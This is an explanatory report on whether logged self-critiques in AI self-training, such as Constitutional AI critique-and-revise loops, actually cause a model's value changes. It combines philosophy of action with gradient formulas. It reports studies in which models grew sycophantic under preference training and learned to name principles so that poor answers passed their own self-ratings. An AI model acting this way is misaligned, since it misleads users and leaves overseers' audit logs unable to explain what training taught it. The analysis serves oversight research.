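# Do logged self-critiques cause the value changes made in AI self-training?

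## What the criterion demands and how a self-critique loop works

Some methods for training AI systems have a language model criticise its own answers. A developer writes a set of principles, for instance a rule against helping with crimes. The model answers a question, critiques the answer using one of the principles, and rewrites the answer to meet the critique. The rewritten answers then serve as training data. This is a self-training loop, meaning training in which a model produces, judges or rewrites data that it, or a close copy, then learns from. The stored principles, critiques, revisions and verdicts make up the critique log. This log may not show why the model's values changed, because a critique can be sensible and true, and be recorded beside the revision, without having had any effect on what the training did.

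*Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the best-known version of the method and includes this example. A user asks a model for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then give the model a stock instruction to identify ways in which its answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model writes that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Given a second instruction to rewrite the answer without such content, the model calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, advises against it and mentions legal trouble. The researchers train on the original question and the rewritten answer. If the trained model now refuses similar requests, we can ask whether the point about privacy had anything to do with the change.

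### How the training works, and where the critiques go

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It writes by picking a fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers. The largest models that Bai and colleagues used have 52 billion of them. During training, a program measures how badly the model does on a batch of examples, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly that way. Each such change is called a gradient update, and a training run consists of many of them.

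Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of ordinary text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on chosen questions and answers, and each update makes the given answer slightly more likely after its question. An explanation of why the answer is good enters the calculation only if someone writes it into the example.

Reinforcement learning works from scores instead. People or another model compare pairs of answers and record which is better. Each record is called a preference label. A separate preference model learns from many of these labels to score any answer. The model in training then writes answers, the preference model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely. When people supply the labels, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

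Bai and colleagues began with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to go along with bad requests. They had 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers; people had written 42,496 of these and a model had written the rest. The helpful model answered each prompt, then critiqued and revised its answer in four rounds, with each later round starting from the previous revision. Each round used one of sixteen principles, drawn at random. Each principle is a pair of instructions like the two in the wifi example, and many of the sixteen overlap. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so the researchers showed it worked examples first.

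The researchers left the critiques out of the fine-tuning that followed. They paired each prompt with its revisions and trained on those pairs, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to another 135,296 prompts. They also switched models. The helpful model had written the critiques and revisions, but the model they fine-tuned had only been pretrained. This second model had never recommended the hacking app and never saw the critique, so "self-critique" is a loose name for the process. However, the wifi revision itself mentions privacy, so if the privacy reason did reach the second model's weights, it did so through the revision.

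In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt. A feedback model, typically a pretrained one, read both answers along with a principle and a multiple-choice question about which was better. In the basic version, the researchers didn't ask it to explain its choice. They used the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B as the preference label, so a label could be, for example, 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. They trained a preference model on these labels and on human labels for helpfulness, then used it to train the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning. By the paper's measurements, this stage made the models significantly more harmless than fine-tuning alone had. The log for this stage contains a principle, two answers and a number, but no critiques.

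Bai and colleagues also tried a variant in which the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its reasoning typically stated which response was better, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. The researchers clamped them to between 40 and 60 per cent because the trained models otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. So even when a label was based on written reasoning, its effect on training depended on a setting the researchers chose by trying several.

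The method has changed since 2022. In January 2026 Anthropic said its approach had "evolved significantly" and that its model Claude now uses a long constitution to generate several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers. Fortune (2026) still described critique and revision by principles as part of the training. Research groups have kept the basic method and varied its details. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) shows how structured a logged critique can be. Its template has the model apply a named principle and give a rationale and a list of required changes, then revise the answer using only that critique. Even so, the fine-tuning set consisted of the initial prompts and revised answers, without the critiques.

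*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) departs from the pattern by training the model to evaluate, criticise and revise its answers. It draws constitutions at random from a large pool so that the model can apply principles it has not met before. The training therefore shapes the critiques too. But the rewards cover format, length and the quality of the answers before and after revision, and none of them measures whether the critique explains the revision.

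### The criterion and its appeal

A developer or regulator could apply the reason-traceability criterion to such a loop, accepting a value change only if it follows from a logged critique that cites a principle. A value change here means a lasting shift, shown in behaviour, in what a model tends to favour or refuse across situations. A new reluctance to help people pry into each other's affairs would count, but a different answer to one question about wifi would not.

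Part of the appeal is that knowing a model's reasons helps an overseer predict its behaviour. If a model refuses to help with the wifi because it has learned to protect privacy, an overseer can work out what it will do when someone asks for help reading a flatmate's letters. That forecast will be wrong if the model has instead learned to avoid the word "hack". Anthropic now builds its constitution around a related idea. It explains its reasons to the model at length because it believes models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways to generalise to new situations. The log could also make oversight easier, since people can read critiques but not weights. Bai and colleagues kept the critique step partly because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent, even though leaving it out made no noticeable difference in their large models.

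There is also a moral side, and the nearest published discussion of it concerns people. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop paper, Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to cause both kinds. On this view, legitimacy depends on how the change came about. Someone who comes to love jazz by going to concerts on a hunch, free to stop at any point, has changed legitimately, but someone whom a cult has drugged and drilled into the same taste has not, regardless of how good the music is.

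The reason-traceability criterion applies the procedural idea to models but changes the test. Ammann's concern is whether the person can steer and halt the process. In a self-training loop, the developers do this, not the model. The criterion requires a recorded reason instead, which is weaker than self-determination because a cult could also keep careful records of how it changes its members. A recorded reason gives the change some legitimacy only if it caused the change, and the existence of a log doesn't establish that.

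### Having a reason and acting because of it

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a well-known version of this problem in a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He points out that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber. Larry wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either want would justify the trip, but Larry goes only for the haircut. On Davidson's view, the haircut is his reason for going because wanting it caused him to go.

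Davidson was writing about beliefs and desires, but his distinction can apply to a language model even if it has neither. It requires only that the critique and the revision be separate events and that someone claim the revision happened because of the critique. In the wifi case, the critique gives two reasons, privacy and the law. Suppose the model would have produced much the same refusal for any request containing the word "hack", since the revision instruction already told it to remove illegal content. Privacy would then be a good reason for the new answer but not what produced it. If the refusal was already determined before the model wrote the critique, the critique is a post-hoc rationalisation, a stated reason made to fit a decision that has other grounds.

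Some philosophers deny that reasons must be causes, and hold that explaining an act by reasons gives its purpose, not its causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how they can still distinguish the reason a person acted on from one she merely had. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it without the taste, but not if it had been unhealthy, then health was her reason. This report doesn't need to settle the dispute about causation, because both sides would test a model the same way, using cases where only one of the candidate reasons applies. For example, to find out whether a model refuses requests because they invade privacy or because they seem illegal, one could ask it for help with reading a partner's diary, which invades privacy but often breaks no law, and with breaking into one's own router after losing the password,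 which sounds like a crime but invades nobody's privacy.

Ten years after the first paper, Davidson raised a harder problem: a reason may cause an act in the wrong way. He imagines a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slip. His desire and belief caused exactly the movement they would have justified, yet he did not let go intentionally. Davidson also discusses Daniel Bennett's example of a gunman who misses his victim by a mile, but whose shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. In such cases, called deviant causal chains, the person gets the result he wanted in a way he never planned. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, observes that the natural repair is to require that the reason cause the act "in the right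 way", but that it is then difficult to spell out what this means. Davidson despaired of doing so.

In training, a critique can easily change a model's behaviour without teaching it the reason in the critique. Suppose the privacy critique does shape the revisions, and thousands of rewritten answers open with a sentence about invading someone's privacy. Fine-tuning on them might teach a model to produce that sentence and refuse whenever a prompt mentions both a neighbour and a router. Such a model would help fewer people break into networks, and the privacy critiques would be among the causes. But it would also refuse a woman who wants to share her own wifi with the family next door, and it might help a stalker who phrases the request differently.

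Something close to this may have happened in practice. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a method in which a model rates its own answer against each principle, then criticises and rewrites it if any rating is too low. They fine-tuned models on the output and found that using the tuned models in the procedure could make the results worse. One explanation they suggest, but did not test, is that the tuned models had learned to copy the structure of good answers and mention principles by name, which could let poor answers pass the self-rating.

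Two of the replies to Davidson's difficulty are useful here. The first requires sensitivity, meaning that a movement is intentional only if it would have varied with the circumstances that bear on the reason. News that the rope had a latch on it would not have stopped the climber's hands from slipping. Similarly, a model that has learned to respect privacy should change its answer when the neighbour has given permission. The second, from Harry Frankfurt, requires that whatever makes a movement an action should guide the movement while it is under way, as well as start it. The standard pipeline has trouble meeting this requirement because the critique is gone by the time anyone computes a gradient update, and only its traces in the revision remain to guide the update.

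### Three links and a complete record

The criterion assumes that the principle shapes the critique, the critique shapes the training signal, and the training signal changes the model's values. Each step can fail while the other two hold, and different experiments provide evidence about each.

The first link, from principle to critique, requires that the principle produced the critique, rather than a verdict the model had already reached. In the wifi example, the model's critique raises privacy, which is not among the seven kinds of fault the instruction lists. This is not a defect in itself, because applying a general rule always means supplying particulars. But an instruction this broad would fit nearly any complaint, so its presence in the log is weak evidence that it produced the critique. Narrower principles are easier to check. *Statutory AI* (2026) has the model criticise its answers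 in light of particular articles of a penal code, so a reader can see whether a critique applies the article or ignores it. (The researchers chose the articles by hand for each category of harm, so they had done some of the judging before the model began.) Better evidence comes from experiments that swap one principle for another to see whether the critique changes to match, or that look for signs that the model had reached its verdict before it wrote the critique.

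For the second link to hold, the critique's content must have shaped the revision, label or reward. This link can be weak, as a sample from Bai and colleagues about stealing from a grocery store shows. In the second round the model's critique calls the answer "perfect", but the revision still adds that assistance programmes could help cover the cost of groceries. In the fourth round the critique objects that talk of the law may be too intense for young children, although the question doesn't mention children, and the revision removes the mention of the law, apparently in response. One sample can't show whether revisions typically follow their critiques, so researchers have to delete or alter critiques in bulk and compare the results.

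If changing the critique in such an experiment changes the revisions, the critique mattered. Unchanged revisions are harder to interpret. The critique may have had no effect, or it may have been one of two sufficient causes, the other being the revision instruction. Davidson discusses the human case, in which someone can act on his own wants even though other forces would have produced the same behaviour without them. Unchanged revisions do at least show that the outcome did not depend on the critique, and that alone should worry an overseer who hopes to control a model through its critiques.

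The third link joins the training signal to the value change. Training must have taught the model what the reason says, across about as wide a range of cases as the reason covers. The log is weakest as evidence for this link, because everything in it predates the update. Bell and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-4.1-mini on data from their critique-and-revision procedure. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning and the other by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse. On a five-point scale of conformity to the principles, the untrained model averaged 1.68, the fine-tuned copy 4.60 and the other copy 1.70. Both copies learned from data produced with the same kind of critique, but only the fine-tuned one changed much. The researchers think it likely that their automatic judge favoured answers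 that list the principles explicitly. If so, part of the improvement may come from naming the principles rather than following them, which would also be a failure of the third link.

Researchers can test this link by training models on the same behaviour with different reasons attached, then questioning them about cases where those reasons support different answers. Other methods start from the trained model and work backwards. Training-data attribution methods estimate which examples caused a given behaviour, and others try to describe in words what an update has taught.

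Even if all three links hold for every entry in a log, the criterion can still fail because something outside the log caused much of the value change. The criterion therefore also requires completeness, meaning that the log omits no important cause. The 2022 pipeline fell far short of this. Its helpful answers and human helpfulness labels had no critiques. Clamping the probabilities changed how extreme the models became, but no principle called for the clamp. Bai and colleagues also report that models with too much reinforcement learning grew overly harsh, or added stock reassurance to most answers to hostile prompts, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They attribute this to over-optimisation against the preference model. A strict overseer would have had to reject that pipeline whatever the critiques were worth, because the basic version of its second stage recorded no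 reasons.

Completeness is also the hardest of the four conditions to confirm, because nothing in a log shows what it leaves out. The evidence has to come from testing models before and after training and comparing their behaviour on topics that no principle covers and no critique would lead anyone to check.

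## Theory: how a critique can reach the weights

A training program computes every gradient update from a formula. A critique that isn't in the formula can affect the update only by changing something that is. We can therefore answer part of the question about critique logs without running an experiment, although the answer depends on the training method. Developers can fine-tune on revisions, train on preference labels, run reinforcement learning on a score, or train on the text of the critiques. In self-distillation, a newer family of methods, the critique changes the target for every word of an answer.

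Some notation is needed. Call the prompt $x$, the model's first answer $y_0$, the critique $c$ and the revision $r$. The letter $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights together, and $p_\theta(r \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with those weights gives to writing $r$ after $x$. Models write in tokens, which are words or word fragments, so the logarithm of this probability is a sum over tokens:

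$$\log p_\theta(r \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $r_{<t}$ is everything before it. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ in front of a quantity means its gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the quantity rises as that weight rises.

### Fine-tuning on revisions

When a developer fine-tunes on prompts and revisions, as Bai and colleagues did in their first stage, one example changes the weights by

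$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The formula contains the prompt, the revision and the current weights. It doesn't contain the critique, the principle or the first answer. In the wifi example, the critique objected that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. Suppose the model had objected instead that the neighbour might sue, and had then written the same revision word for word. Every weight would have moved by exactly the same amount.

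Statisticians would say that the revision screens off the critique from the update. One thing screens off another when, once we know the first, the second tells us nothing more about the outcome. Think of a university that marks exam scripts anonymously. How a student prepared affects her mark, but only through what she wrote in the exam, and an examiner who has the script in front of him would learn nothing more about the mark from her study diary. In symbols, with the weights before the update held fixed,

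$$P(\Delta\theta \mid x, r, c) = P(\Delta\theta \mid x, r)$$

The critique may still have affected the weights, since a different critique might have led to a different revision, and so to a different update. Screening off means only that any influence the critique had must have gone through the text of the revision.

An auditor therefore cannot tell from the trained model whether a critique log is real. Suppose a developer loses the log and has another model invent new critiques to fit the old revisions. Repeating the training with the same prompts, revisions and random choices would produce the same model, weight for weight. The auditor would have to give different critiques to the model that wrote the revisions and see whether it writes something else.

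The formula also shows what to measure there. Write $q$ for the probabilities of the model that produces the critiques and revisions. Averaged over everything that model might write about one first answer, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta \sum_r \bar q(r) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x), \qquad \bar q(r) = \sum_c q(c \mid x, y_0)\, q(r \mid x, y_0, c)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $\bar q(r)$ is the overall chance of getting revision $r$, whichever critique came before it. Training pulls the model towards $\bar q$. If half the critiques are about privacy and half are about the law, and the revisions match, then the trained model will tend to refuse on privacy grounds about half the time, and the critiques will have visibly affected it. If every critique leads to the same stock refusal, $\bar q$ is what it would have been with any other set of critiques.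 The critiques' effect on the trained model therefore depends on how much $q(r \mid x, y_0, c)$ changes when $c$ changes, which is the second link.

### Training on preference labels

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), call the better answer of a pair $y_w$ and the worse one $y_l$, for "win" and "lose". The method compares the model in training with a frozen copy called the reference, which is usually the model as it was at the start. For any answer $y$, let

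$$h_\theta(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference, and negative if less. The constant $\beta$ comes from the theory behind the method, where it sets how heavily to penalise the model for drifting from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the gradient, which gives the update

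$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, \beta \, \sigma\big(h_\theta(y_l) - h_\theta(y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. That value is close to 1 when the model ranks the pair very wrongly and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly, so pairs the model gets wrong count for more. The term in brackets makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely.

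If a judge wrote a long critique of both answers before choosing, all that remains of it in this formula is which answer carries the $w$. For a given pair there are only two possible updates. At the first step, when the model still equals its reference, they are exact opposites. A critique of three hundred words has become one binary choice. (If the pair consists of a first answer and its revision, the critique may also have shaped the wording of the revision, as in fine-tuning.)

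The bracket, however, contains every difference between the two answers, including those that no critique mentions. A small invented example shows how much this can matter. It uses the stock reassurance that Bai and colleagues noticed in their over-trained models.

Suppose the critiques always cite privacy. Of the chosen answers, 80 per cent point out a privacy problem, against 20 per cent of the rejected ones. Reassuring phrases also happen to occur in 70 per cent of the chosen answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, and no critique mentions them. Now take a toy model with just two adjustable weights, $\theta_1$ for privacy and $\theta_2$ for reassurance:

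$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \theta_1 f_1(y) + \theta_2 f_2(y) + b(y) - \log Z_\theta(x)$$

$f_1(y)$ is 1 if the answer raises privacy and 0 if not, $f_2(y)$ does the same for reassuring phrases, and $b(y)$ covers everything about the answer that training can't change. $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the bracket. This leaves the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected answer, which averages 0.6 for privacy and 0.5 for reassurance.

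At the first step the model equals its reference, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both answers and $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the sizes of the two gradients are

$$0.1 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.6 = 0.03 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.025$$

The weight for reassurance accounts for $0.025/0.055$, or about 45 per cent, of the total movement, although the log contains nothing about reassurance. Rewriting every critique to praise reassurance and ignore privacy would not change these two numbers, as long as the labels stayed the same.

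The 45 per cent shouldn't be taken too literally, because it depends on giving each feature one weight on the same scale, and real models have billions of weights that don't line up with features in this way. It also describes only the first training step. If the judge chose its labels only on privacy and the phrases just tended to accompany it, enough training on enough varied pairs would move the credit back towards privacy, because the phrases would not help predict the label once privacy was taken into account. If the judge also favoured the phrases without disclosing it, their weight would stay high. The first step is the same in both cases, and a short training run may end before the weights begin to differ.

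Something similar happens in real training. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, an open language model whose training data is public. They asked it factual questions, told it that its correct answers were wrong, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The rate rose from 12 per cent before the DPO stage to 32 per cent after it. Yet they found no examples of this behaviour in the preference data. Only 4 per cent of the examples had more than one turn of conversation, and a user corrected the model on a fact in just 11, typically asking it to update something it had missed.

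The cause seems to be which model wrote the answers. In half of the main dataset, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote all the chosen answers and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The large model gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often. Training on that half alone produced a rate of giving in of 35 per cent. When Blank and colleagues kept the same pairs but swapped the labels, the rate fell to 0.6 per cent, well below its level before training. Fine-tuning on only the chosen answers from the full dataset produced less than half of DPO's increase, which is consistent with the model learning much of the behaviour from the difference between the two writers. The data did not include logged self-critiques, but a judge writing one for each pair would have found no instances of giving in to mention.

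### Reinforcement learning from a score

For reinforcement learning, call the model's answers to one prompt $y_1, \dots, y_G$ and their scores $s_i$. A simple version of the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (s_i - \bar s)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score of the group, so an answer has to beat the average to become more likely. A critique can act here only by changing a score. If all the answers get the same score, the update is zero, however much their critiques differ.

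The multiplier $s_i - \bar s$ is also the same for every token in an answer. Suppose an answer refuses to help with the wifi on privacy grounds, closes with a line of reassurance and scores well. The update reinforces the reassurance as much as the refusal, and only other answers that contain one without the other can correct this. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls the single score an information bottleneck because it omits any explanation of what went wrong that the feedback may contain.

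If the score comes from a preference model, the reason is one step further away. In the 2022 pipeline, the preference model learned from the AI labels without a record of which principle was used for each label, so its scores reflect something like an average over all the principles. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles this way made the preference model notably more robust, but it also means that nobody can trace a particular score to a particular principle.

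Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general result about what such training does to any behaviour, whether or not anyone had it in mind. They consider the ideal outcome of training that raises the score while penalising distance from the starting model. Let $g(y)$ measure some behaviour, such as whether an answer contains a reassuring phrase, and let $\kappa$ be the strength of the optimisation. (They write it as $\beta$, but it is the inverse of the $\beta$ in DPO.) When $\kappa$ is small,

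$$\text{change in the average of } g \;\approx\; \kappa \, \mathrm{Cov}\big(g(y), s(y)\big)$$

The covariance on the right is positive if the starting model's answers to the prompt tend to score higher when they show more of the behaviour. If the behaviour is either present or absent, the covariance equals $P(1-P)$ times the gap in average score between answers with it and answers without it, where $P$ is how often the starting model shows it. Suppose 20 per cent of answers contain reassuring phrases, and these score half a point higher on average than the rest. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the phrases' frequency rises by about $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.008$, from 20 to 20.8 per cent.

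The critique's wording does not enter this calculation, so whether a behaviour spreads depends on its covariance with the score, even if every critique praises the behaviour or none mentions it. Growth also depends on the factor $P(1-P)$, so a behaviour that the starting model almost never shows can hardly grow at first, however good the reasons for it. The approximation breaks down under strong optimisation, when a few rare answers with very high scores can dominate the change and even reverse its direction. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in reward were common and caused the behaviour to drift in every configuration they examined.

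### Scores computed from the critique's own words

The words of a critique might seem to matter more if the score comes directly from them. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, built such a system. A judge, which in their experiments is a language model, writes a sentence or two about what an answer leaves out. A second program, an embedding model, turns the answer and the critique into two long lists of numbers, $A$ and $C$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The rating is the cosine of the angle between them:

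$$\text{rating} = \frac{A \cdot C}{\lVert A \rVert \, \lVert C \rVert}$$

An answer's score is its similarity to its critique, with both texts represented as lists of numbers. The score is 1 if the lists point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. This assumes that the judge found little missing if its critique stays close to the answer. If the judge finds nothing missing, the answer gets a 1. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one for DPO.

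In this system, changing the critique's wording changes the rating even when the answer stays the same, and may change the label. The wording also breaks ties, so only 2 per cent of pairs tied under the new ratings, compared with 43 per cent when the same judge gave marks out of ten. In one example, two answers about why plants matter had both received an 8. Their new ratings, on the same scale, were 7.42 and 7.58, so the words the judge happened to use determined which answer the model should imitate.

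But the rating measures how much the critique and the answer overlap, not how strong an objection is. One prompt asked for a sea snake that can stay in the fire. A model's answer was that the yellow-bellied sea snake can withstand brief exposure because of its nervous system and skin secretions. The judge's critique was that the answer needed more detail about the secretions. The answer received a high rating, 8.78, because both texts discussed the secretions, though the critique contained no objection to the claim that a snake can survive fire. In another case, the judge failed to follow its instructions and wrote only "wim", the abbreviation for the method's name. The formula still produced a rating of 5.34, and that answer lost the comparison.

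These critiques caused the labels, but their quality as criticism played no part. Similarly, a wish caused Davidson's climber to let go of the rope, but he didn't let go on purpose. Stranges and Yang call their ratings interpretable only in the sense that people can read the text behind each number. The practical benefit was also small. A model trained this way beat the original in 52.0 per cent of comparisons, against 50.1 per cent with ordinary marks and 49.9 per cent with random ones. The differences were not statistically significant.

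### Training on the critiques themselves

A developer can put the critique into the training text, so that the model learns to produce it along with the revision. The quantity that training raises is then

$$\log p_\theta(c, r \mid x, y_0) = \log p_\theta(c \mid x, y_0) + \log p_\theta(r \mid x, y_0, c)$$

Now the critique's words enter the update. Raising $\log p_\theta(c \mid x, y_0)$ makes the model more likely to write this critique when it reads this answer. Raising $\log p_\theta(r \mid x, y_0, c)$ makes it more likely to revise in this way after this critique. Neither is the same as raising $\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$, the log-probability of giving the better answer straight away. The model might learn to critique answers about hacking very well and still recommend the app in its first answer.

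It might also improve, because the same weights produce both the critiques and the answers. To a first approximation, one training step on a critique changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ by

$$\eta \; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x, y_0)$$

where the dot means multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding up the results. If writing the critique and giving the answer depend on the same weights in the same direction, the sum is positive and the lesson carries over. Influence functions, a tool for tracing behaviour to training examples, build on products of this kind. No theorem says that the sum is positive for critiques and the answers they recommend. Learning to review restaurants may improve someone's cooking, but one would want to taste it first.

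A developer can also keep the critique in the model's input and train only on the revision, which raises only $\log p_\theta(r \mid x, y_0, c)$. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that learn from feedback in words. It reports that early work dropped the critique and trained on the improved answer, while later work kept the critique as context so that models would learn how corrections follow from critiques. It also warns that models trained this way may learn to follow any critique, including a mistaken one. That would also be a value change, though an unwelcome one, and it could happen even if every critique in the log were sound and none recommended it.

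### Self-distillation: a target for every token

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. In context distillation the two are the same model, but the teacher has extra text in its input. The student learns to answer without that text as it would have answered with it. Anthropic had used context distillation to prepare its models before the 2022 paper, and Bai and colleagues left it out because reinforcement learning improved the models much more. In 2026 several research groups took up a version in which the extra text is feedback on the model's latest answer.

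The method of Hübotter and colleagues works as follows. The student writes an answer $y$ to the prompt. Feedback $c$ arrives, for instance an error message from running its code. The teacher doesn't write a new answer. The program runs the same model over the existing answer again, this time with the feedback in its input, and records how probable each possible next token now is at each position. Training then reduces the distance between the two sets of predictions:

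$$L = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\Big\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\Big)$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which is zero only if they agree. The program holds the teacher's predictions fixed during the update, because otherwise training could also close the gap by teaching the model to ignore feedback. The resulting update has the same form as in reinforcement learning, except that in place of one score per answer there is a separate multiplier for each candidate token $v$ at each position:

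$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose that, after the wifi question, the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as its first word, and that this falls to 0.1 when the privacy critique is in its context. The multiplier for "Sure" is $\log(0.1/0.6)$, or about $-1.8$, so training makes that word less likely. A different critique can produce different multipliers for the same answer, but only by changing the teacher's predictions. Two critiques that change those predictions in the same way therefore have the same effect on training, even if they mean different things to a human reader.

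The shift can even go against the feedback's meaning. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a larger model writing feedback on each step. When the larger model marked a step correct without repeating it, the multipliers on that step were mostly negative, so training would have made the small model less likely to write it. The problem went away when the larger model copied out the correct steps and rewrote only from the first mistake onwards. Kara and Ersoy suspect that this is because language models tend to continue text by copying similar passages from their input. At each method's best checkpoint, the small model averaged 35.8 per cent on 30 test problems with this form of feedback, 30.6 per cent when the teacher had a full reference solution, and 19.7 per cent with reinforcement learning on right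 and wrong answers. An auditor who read "this step is correct" in a log could not have told from those words whether training had encouraged the step.

The best evidence so far that the reason given in a critique can itself reach the weights comes from Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They collected wrong answers to logic puzzles and mathematics problems and located the first faulty sentence in each. Each critique quoted that sentence and explained why it was wrong. They then measured how the critique changed the teacher's predictions just after the faulty sentence, compared with error-free stretches of the same answer. To control for the mere presence of a critique, they subtracted the effect of a critique of a different problem.

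When the teacher was given only the correct solution, its predictions barely changed at the student's errors. They did change there when it was given critiques by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model. On the logic puzzles, the probability of the student's mistaken text fell 0.62 standard deviations more at errors than elsewhere. This difference was 0.47 when the critiques contained only the reason and 0.16 when they contained only the quotation. With a larger teacher, the quotation alone had an effect in the wrong direction. The quotation mostly determined where the predictions changed, and the reason determined how they changed.

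This is close to what a reason-traceability criterion needs, since the training signal changes when the experiment changes the reason. But it is still some way from value change, because the tasks have right answers and the critics could see the correct solution. When the 1.7-billion-weight student wrote its own critiques, the 0.62 fell to 0.07. On the logic puzzles, the teacher's top prediction after an error became a word like "Wait" or "But" in 24 per cent of the positions examined, against 8 per cent in error-free stretches. So part of what the student immediately learns is to stop and think again at that point, and once the critique is gone it has to find the reason by itself. A model that learned from privacy critiques in this way might hesitate as readily over giving a locksmith's phone number as over recommending a hacking app.

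Other recent methods give the teacher different information. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model critiques a stronger one, and the critique affects training only through the teacher's predictions. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) gives the teacher a rubric, a written list of what a good answer to the question should contain, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would reduce the rubric to one number. A developer could presumably give the teacher a principle instead of a critique. The update would then depend directly on the principle's wording, and there would be no critiques to log.

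Some methods combine these routes. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses the model's second attempt, written after feedback, to improve its first attempt, written without any. This resembles fine-tuning on revisions. Each revision is a sample of what the model would say with the critique in its input, so fine-tuning on many of them pushes the student towards the same kind of target that self-distillation uses directly. However, a revision contains only one token at each position, while the teacher's predictions give the probability of every possible token. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the student uses a critique to rewrite the end of a faulty answer, and the teacher then scores the new ending with the critique still in its input. The critique therefore shapes both the training text and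 the target for each token, so an experiment that blocked only one of these routes would underestimate the critique's effect.

### Which routes exist, and how much passes along them

The formulas rule out some claims about a log. If a developer fine-tunes on revisions alone, the model "learned from its critiques" only to the extent that the critiques changed the revisions. If the developer trains on preference labels or scores for existing answers, the claim is true only if the critiques changed some of those labels or scores. A critique that merely explains a choice the judge would have made anyway contributes nothing. A developer who trains on the critiques, or uses a teacher model that has them in its context, can make a stronger claim, because the words of the critiques affect the update directly. But the model may be learning how to write critiques, or when to say "Wait", rather than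 different values.

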